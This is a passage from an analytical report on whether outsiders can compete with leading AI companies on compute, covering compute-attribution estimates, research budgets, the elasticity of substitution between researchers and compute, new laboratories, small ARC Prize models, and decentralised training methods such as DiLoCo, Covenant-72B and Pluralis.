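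Those errors could change the results for outside developers. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from a model's parameters and training tokens. For DeepSeek-V3 they get about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is consistent with counting all 671 billion parameters. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP is about 18 times lower. The developer effect of 2.3 estimated for DeepSeek is therefore probably far too small.

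The same error affects an important check. Compute figures for the largest closed models are outside estimates, so Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those models. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period. It scored 73.2%, against 30.2% for Llama 2 70B, a gap of 1.8 points on the logarithmic scale. They credit compute with 1.5 of those points. With Epoch's figure and the same β, compute would account for only about 0.5, and most of the improvement would come from better methods and data supplied by an outsider.

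The analysis's figure for GPT-4.5's compute also looks too high. It uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, but Epoch AI's high estimates for the same run, 100,000 H100s and 165 days, come to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP at a third of peak speed. Even at the lower figure, compute would explain 2.2 of the 2.5 points by which GPT-4.5 improved on Llama 2 70B. The claim that leaders reach the top mainly through compute therefore still holds for OpenAI, but it doesn't describe how DeepSeek got close.

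The analysis can't separate the effect of compute from that of techniques that work only in large models, so it counts both as effects of compute. Mertens and colleagues checked whether β had risen over time, as it might if new scale-dependent methods had arrived. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to about 0.80 in the last, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

The results also rest mainly on one test, although a mathematics test gave similar results. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models such as o1 because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute these models use when answering. When they included ten such models, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier but mattered less.

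### What the leaders spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion research compute budget in 2024. The estimate relies on press reports of $3 billion for "training" and $1 billion for "research". The $1 billion is an annual charge for spending that OpenAI spreads over several years. Epoch assumed two years, so it doubled the charge to $2 billion. With three years, the total budget would be $6 billion, and the share spent on final runs would fall from about 10% to 8%. The press reports relied on documents from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

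At $2 an hour for each chip, the remaining $4.5 billion would rent about 257,000 H100s for a year, or about 32,000 machines with eight chips each. That money also covered synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released, so not all of it paid for tests of new ideas. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, and that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training that year and about $2.7 billion on serving customers. Anthropic's figures don't separate experiments from final runs.

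The leading companies' spending on experiments doesn't show that small tests are unreliable. Denain and Wu say only that the experiments vary in size, and a company with hundreds of researchers could spend the same money on a huge number of small ones. Settling the question would require published data on how often results from small runs held up in larger ones, and the leading companies keep those records private.

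### Whether good researchers can make up for missing compute

A group with little compute could try to compensate with better ideas and more careful experiments. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company minimizing the cost of a given amount of research will use σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs replace each other fairly easily if σ is above 1, but if σ is 0, extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

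Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used the relation

ln(compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

and got 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages shrank as a share of their research costs.

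They then allowed for the growing size of AI models. If researchers need experiments close to full size, the relevant price is that of one such experiment, which rose faster than wages. With this change, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that researchers can't substitute for large experiments at all.

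The difference matters a great deal to an outsider. Suppose that a group has as many researchers as a leader but less compute, and that the two inputs carry equal weight in the formula. The group's research output, as a share of the leader's, would be:

| Elasticity | With a tenth of the compute | With a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (first estimate) | 46% | 35% |
| 0.89 (first method, other compute prices) | 29% | 7% |
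| 0 (full-size experiments) | 10% | 1% |

The middle row comes from a check in which Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of 1.

Neither estimate is solid. Both rest on 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, a company can run the same number of full-size experiments every year, but the second estimate is supposed to measure the effect of changes in that number. Whitfill and Wu say that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate relies on the same assumption but uses somewhat better data.

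The answer may also depend on how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run at a thousandth of full size predicts the large result, a company can do a thousand tests with the compute of one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu include this benefit in their formula but treat it as constant. Getting better at extrapolating would let a group do the same research with less compute, and may be a more realistic aim for outsiders than matching the leaders' budgets.

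Later work has not settled the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on whether compute is a bottleneck as mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments, human labour, data and compute for training among the things that could run short. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) omits experiments from its model and leaves the problem to future research.

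The answer also affects how far AI researchers could extend the leaders' advantage. If σ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, adding more AI researchers eventually stops helping. Whitfill and Wu find that in that case research could keep accelerating only if new ideas became easier to find as methods improved, which they consider implausible.

### Reinforcement learning and open weights

Most of this evidence concerns pre-training, although much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale too, but knows of no experiment that shows this cleanly. One reason to expect this dependence is that training can reward only answers the model gets right. If a model solves a problem 25% of the time, eight attempts have a 90% chance of including a correct answer. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is 0.8%,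 and the model learns almost nothing. A method could therefore fail on a small model and work well on a large one.

Outsiders can test post-training methods, unlike pre-training methods, by downloading a large model that someone else has already paid to train. The Allen Institute did this when it tested direct preference optimisation on Llama 2. These tests can still be expensive. Teaching DeepSeek-V3 to reason took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take eight H100s about seven years.

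### Methods unlike any in the data

Gundlach's and Mertens's groups studied language models that learn by predicting text, and Whitfill and Wu studied the companies best known for building them. No scaling curve exists yet for the kind of system Sutskever hopes for, which would learn from a few examples, or the kind Byrnes expects, which would work like the cortex. Such a system might need very little compute or far more than anyone has.

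Past progress is a poor guide to how much better a different design would be, partly because the measured speed of progress depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at twofold when measured against ordinary transformers.

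An inventor with little computing power could show that a new method lowers error in a small model, but researchers at the leading companies might still wonder whether the advantage would hold at large scale. A small system that did something the largest transformers can't do, such as learning a new trade in a few days, would be convincing despite its size.

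## Outside attempts now under way: new laboratories and training over the internet

Several laboratories founded since 2024 are mostly looking for new ideas, trying to build AI that learns in ways today's models can't. Other outsiders keep the usual methods but try to train models without their own data centre, by connecting computers over the internet. These internet projects matter more for first demonstrations at scale, since they could give people with an idea but little money somewhere to test it.

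### Six new laboratories

The sums in the table are what each laboratory had raised by the date shown.

| Laboratory | Founders came from | Money raised | Big technology companies behind it | Aim | Earlier work it builds on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | OpenAI | $7 billion, August 2026 | Nvidia, Alphabet | Models that generalise better and keep learning | Nothing published by August 2026 |
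| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | $2 billion, July 2025 | Nvidia, AMD | Models that customers can adapt | Tinker, a service for training open models |
| AMI Labs | Meta | $1 billion, March 2026 | Nvidia, Samsung | Models that learn about the physical world from video | V-JEPA 2, from Meta |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | Nvidia, Google | Learning by trial and error, without human examples | AlphaZero, from DeepMind |
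| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | $2 billion, October 2025 | Nvidia | American open-weight frontier models | Asimov, which answers questions about a company's code |
| Adaption Labs | Cohere | $50 million, February 2026 | None in that round | Models that adapt cheaply while in use | Sara Hooker's research on small models |

These sums total about $13 billion, less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, so none of the six can win by doing what the leading companies do on the same scale.

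They are outsiders in that no leading company decides what they work on, but they have close ties to the leaders. Five of the six have founders who came straight from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, and Hooker worked at Google before she joined Cohere. Nvidia has invested in the same five. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has stakes in SSI and Ineffable, so it would share in the profits if either overtook Google DeepMind.

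In March 2026 Nvidia agreed to supply Thinking Machines with at least a gigawatt of its next-generation Vera Rubin chips, more than half the power OpenAI's data centres drew at the end of 2025. A young laboratory can apparently get compute on that scale if a supplier wants more customers, but it then depends on that supplier. It can also lose staff to the leading companies. Two of Thinking Machines' co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026, a few months after another had left for Meta.

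Thinking Machines and Reflection use much the same methods as the leaders, so their success would show that capabilities spread but would give little evidence about whether the next method will come from outside. The other four are better tests of that.

### What the laboratories have to show

SSI is the best funded of the new laboratories and has revealed the least about its work. It published no research in its first two years, and its website had little more than a mission statement and a jobs page, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put its total funding at $7 billion and expected a first product soon. גלעד's *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (2026) reports that the product is meant to overcome the limited memory of existing models and adapt to each user in real time. That resembles the system Ilya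 Sutskever described in 2025, which would learn a job by doing it.

The advance praise for SSI's model was weak evidence. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, wrote that he had access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name it, but others guessed that it was SSI's, partly because a16z has invested in SSI. That investment is also a reason to discount his enthusiasm.

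SSI's spending plans are more informative. In November 2025, Sutskever considered $3 billion enough to prove an idea. SSI has since more than doubled its funding, and Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026. SSI expects the deal to give it ten times as much compute within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*), using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*). SSI now wants far more compute than it had when Sutskever made his argument, perhaps because something worked in small tests and it wants to try it at full size, or perhaps because small tests were inconclusive.

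AMI Labs can point to published results, although Meta paid for them. Yann LeCun's method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), hides part of a video and has one network, the encoder E, turn both the visible part x and the hidden part y into short lists of numbers. A second network, P, predicts one list from the other. Training reduces

error = |P(E(x)) − E(y)|

so the model can ignore details such as the movement of every leaf. An encoder could cheat by producing the same list for every video, which would make the error zero. Researchers prevent this by using a slowly changing copy of the encoder for the hidden part.

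In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a model of this kind with 1.2 billion parameters, on more than a million hours of video. It then needed only 62 hours of robot recordings to learn how a robot arm's movements change a scene. To plan, the system generates several sequences of movements, predicts the outcome of each and picks the one whose outcome is closest to a picture of the goal. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms in 65–80% of attempts. The result supports LeCun's view that models can learn things from video that they don't learn from text, but moving objects is very different from the work people now give to language models.

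David Silver, who founded Ineffable, led the work on DeepMind's AlphaZero. In 2017 the program learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, and within a day it could beat the best existing programs. AlphaZero is the strongest evidence that a machine can go beyond human knowledge without copying it. But a game has a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games at no risk. Most work has neither a clear score nor a simulator to practice in. Training AlphaZero was also expensive, because it took 5,000 of Google's chips to generate the practice games. If Ineffable's method needs experience on that scale, $1.1 billion may not last long.

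Adaption comes closest to testing Hooker's claim that good research can replace compute. Its $50 million is about a third of MiniMax's disclosed research spending.

### The small models of the ARC Prize

The ARC Prize is a yearly competition that lets people with very little compute compare ideas. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, is a harder version of the original puzzle set.

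| Model | Made by | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | A doctoral student and a colleague | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Sapient Intelligence, a startup | 27 million | 40% | 5% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | A researcher at Samsung | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Winner of the 2025 contest | A team from Nvidia | 4 billion | – | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Google | Undisclosed | 96% | 85% |

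The three smallest models were scored on public puzzles, and the other two on hidden ones. The difference matters because the Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored only 32% and 2% when the organisers tested it on hidden puzzles.

The Tiny Recursive Model compensates for its small size by repeatedly revising a draft answer and a set of notes. Its two-layer network updates the notes six times and then the answer once. It runs this cycle three times, and repeats the whole procedure up to 16 times. This gives up to 672 layers of calculation (2 × 7 × 3 × 16) with only two layers' worth of parameters. Training took about three days on four H100s, which would cost less than $600 at $2 an hour per chip.

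Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, published in October 2025, scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (5%) but lower than xAI's Grok 4 (16%). Google's newer model reached 45% the following month and 85% three months after that.

Nvidia's winning team used parts of the Tiny Recursive Model alongside a Qwen model that it had trained further on artificial puzzles. The organisers examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and found that its two-level design, which its makers had compared to the brain, added little over an ordinary transformer of the same size. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly refining the answer.

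These models show that one person can still find a useful idea for a few hundred dollars. However, they learn only the kind of puzzle they train on, and nobody has turned one into a general-purpose system. The leading companies caught up on this test by improving their general-purpose models.

### How DiLoCo works

In ordinary training, each machine works on its own share of the batch, and the machines combine their results before any of them starts the next step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that means sending 20 gigabytes. Links between machines in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes a second, but an internet connection of one gigabit a second needs 160 seconds to send that much.

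In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that makes these exchanges rare. It has four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy alone on its own data for some hundreds of steps, ending with θᵣ.
3. Each site works out its net change, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ, and sends only that.
4. An outer optimiser averages the changes and applies them to the shared model, which every site then copies.

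In its simplest form the last step is

θ(new) = θ − α × average of Δᵣ

where α sets how far to move. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and three sites end up with 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. The changes are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, with an average of 0.06. If α is 1, the new value is 0.94. If α is 0.65, it is 0.961. DiLoCo itself also adds momentum, so that changes which keep pointing the same way build up speed.

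The saving depends on how long a training step takes. Prime Intellect, a startup that trained a model of this size over the internet, needed about 23 seconds a step. If its sites had exchanged 20 gigabytes after every step, each exchange would have taken 160 seconds, and the sites would have spent 87% of the time waiting. With one exchange every 500 steps, they would have waited 1.4% of the time.

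The drawback is that the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which wastes compute. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that a run across eight sites needs 1.5 times as much compute as a run at one site to get the same result. If each further eightfold increase in sites multiplied the compute needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 sites would need six times as much as a single data centre.

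### The largest runs so far

The computation in the table is six operations per parameter for each token, except for Pluralis, which measured its own.

| Model | Organisation | Finished | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | Nous Research | First run, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
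| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI, formerly Templar | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 |

xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, roughly a thousand times as much as the largest of these. Even Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, took 12 times as much as Covenant-72B.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe how they shrank the exchanges further. After every 30 steps, each site divides its changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block. It rounds each of these to two bits and adds a 12-bit label for its position. Each block then takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction that cuts an update to the whole model from 288 gigabytes to about two.

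Each site stores the changes it didn't send and adds 95% of that remainder to the next round's changes. If a parameter keeps changing by the same small amount, its accumulated change can grow to 20 times that amount, which gives it a good chance of eventually being in the top 64.

The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips worked 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1's chips worked only 82% of the time, even though it was a much smaller model and exchanged updates less often. But at the link speeds Lidin and colleagues give, 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads, a site would need over two minutes to upload its own update and about ten to download 19 others. An exchange would take roughly 70 seconds if those speeds apply to each of a site's eight chips. An ordinary home connection would therefore have been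 too slow.

Anyone could join, so the project also had to deal with faulty or dishonest contributors. A program called Gauntlet measured the model's error on a few samples before and after applying a site's update, and the network rewarded useful updates through the Bittensor blockchain. To catch people who copied others' work, Gauntlet checked whether an update helped more on the data assigned to that site than on other data. On average, 24 sites submitted updates in each round, and the project used 17 of them.

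Covenant-72B did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained with nearly twice as much computation. It scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), but lower on a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet, because Covenant had newer and better training data. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, calls it a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. That puts it two to three years behind the frontier, compared with a few months for the best open-weight models.

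Size alone didn't help much. In the same tests, Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

### Who supplies the machines

Each site contributing to Covenant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and a machine with eight of them costs several hundred thousand dollars. Pluralis tried to include people with ordinary graphics cards, which have too little memory to hold a whole model. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora* how Pluralis split the model into seven stages. Each machine held one stage and sent its results, compressed a hundredfold, over the internet to a machine holding the next stage. Machines working on the same stage occasionally averaged a small part of their parameters.

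Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part in the training run, with about 60 connected at any time. Training continued throughout as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of computing power, the run processed 63% as much text as a comparable run on H100s in a data centre.

The scale was still tiny. Running at a third of their peak speed, 27 H100s could have done the same computation in the same 40 days for about $52,000, at $2 an hour each. Covenant's run would have cost roughly $800,000 on the same terms. So a startup with a few million dollars can already rent more compute than any of these networks has used for a training run.

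Pluralis limited outside machines to about 60 and turned away most requests to join. But the requests came from only 612 separate internet addresses. Even if all of them had connected at once, the network would probably have had only as much computing power as a few hundred H100s. The machines' median memory was 504 gigabytes, far more than a home computer has, which suggests that many were servers, perhaps rented ones.

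Pluralis also stopped the run at 60,000 steps, although it had scheduled 154,900, or about 1.3 trillion tokens. A model whose training stops partway through its schedule usually performs worse than one that completes a schedule of the same length, so a finished run might produce better results.

A training run open to anyone can still be centrally controlled. About 44 of Pluralis's own machines handled the first and last stages and part of every other stage, and a Pluralis server controlled who could join. Avraham and colleagues want contributors to jointly own models trained this way, with nobody holding all the parameters. But Pluralis had machines at every stage of this run and regularly saved copies, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model.

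After its training run, Covenant AI left Bittensor in a dispute over control. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, of asserting authority over Covenant's part of the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. The price of the network's currency fell by 15%. In April 2026 there were plans to train a trillion-parameter model on the part Covenant had left, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). BlockEden, which sells services to blockchain developers, called the plan a bet that the network's payments matter more than the people who built it.

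Donated chips have taken outsiders further than pooled ones. Marin, a project that publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes, began training a model with 535 billion parameters in September 2026. A family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the compute, as Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains. The model uses 23 billion parameters for each token, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December:

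6 × (23 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is five times Covenant's total. Marin also announced in advance the error it expects the finished model to reach, which gives the public a rare chance to check how well small runs predict a large one. But few projects can count on a gift of this size, and this one again came from the fortune of the industry's main supplier.

### How far this can grow

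Epoch AI found that the largest internet-based training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for leading models. If both rates continued, the internet-based runs would catch up in five and a half years. But more recent growth has been slower. Covenant-72B came 16 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much computation. That is 4.7-fold growth a year, which is too slow to close the gap. The twentyfold rate comes largely from the first years, when the projects were small enough to grow quickly.

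The technology probably leaves room for much larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that combining existing ways of compressing and scheduling the exchanges would allow runs hundreds of times the size of INTELLECT-1, although nobody has tested all of them together. It is less sure that anyone could find enough chips, and offers two comparisons:

- **Folding@home**, a project in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. In 100 days, a network that fast could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the original GPT-4.
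- **Bitcoin's network** contains about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre of around a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

From these, Epoch AI concludes that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but probably won't catch up with the leaders this decade. The range fits a starting point of about 8 × 10^16 operations a second, which is also what Covenant's batch sizes and timings imply. Epoch AI gives a figure more than ten times higher for the same network, apparently by mistake. As a result, it says the largest AI data centres are about 300 times faster than the network, when the true ratio is closer to 4,000.

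Reaching the upper end of the range would also require a source of money. Bitcoin miners buy equipment because they expect to earn back its cost. A training network would have to sell its model or a currency tied to it, and a model two years behind free alternatives is hard to sell. Epoch AI expects the networks to remain the business of small companies, since anyone who can afford a data centre will find that more efficient.

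Reinforcement learning suits slow connections better than pre-training does, because scattered machines can generate attempts at a problem with a slightly outdated copy of the model while a central group of chips does the training. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, using four times as much compute to generate attempts as to train the model. But it used a centralised setup for the larger INTELLECT-3.

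Prime Intellect now also sells compute, training services and an AI agent for programmers. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 copies of the agent rewrote its software in two weeks. They used over 200 billion tokens from Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3, which Prime Intellect runs itself. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, that many tokens would have cost $10 million. So far, open weights have probably done more than pooled graphics cards to let small companies work as the leaders do.

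### When one company links its own data centres

"Decentralised training" can also mean that a large company spreads a single run over several of its own sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, Nvidia has tested training across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, and Microsoft plans to connect its largest sites in the same way. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates this practice from community projects, and the two have quite different effects on concentration.

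Electricity is the main reason to spread a training run across many sites. A power company may be able to supply several hundred megawatts at each of many sites but not ten gigawatts at one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run across 23 American sites, joined in a ring by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. The run would last 100 days and use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training.

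These sites wouldn't need DiLoCo, because they could exchange results after every step while lengthening the run by less than 5%. Each step would take about five seconds. A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre, and sending the data for a model with 72 trillion parameters would take about another 0.2 seconds. The links would have to carry six million gigabits a second, a hundred million times a typical home upload speed. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

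A company with that much money can pay to solve the problem that limits the volunteers, and can also use the volunteers' methods if they prove useful. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind and Meta have done a lot of the research on training over slow connections, partly because it could help them cope with broken machines and keep using older chips.
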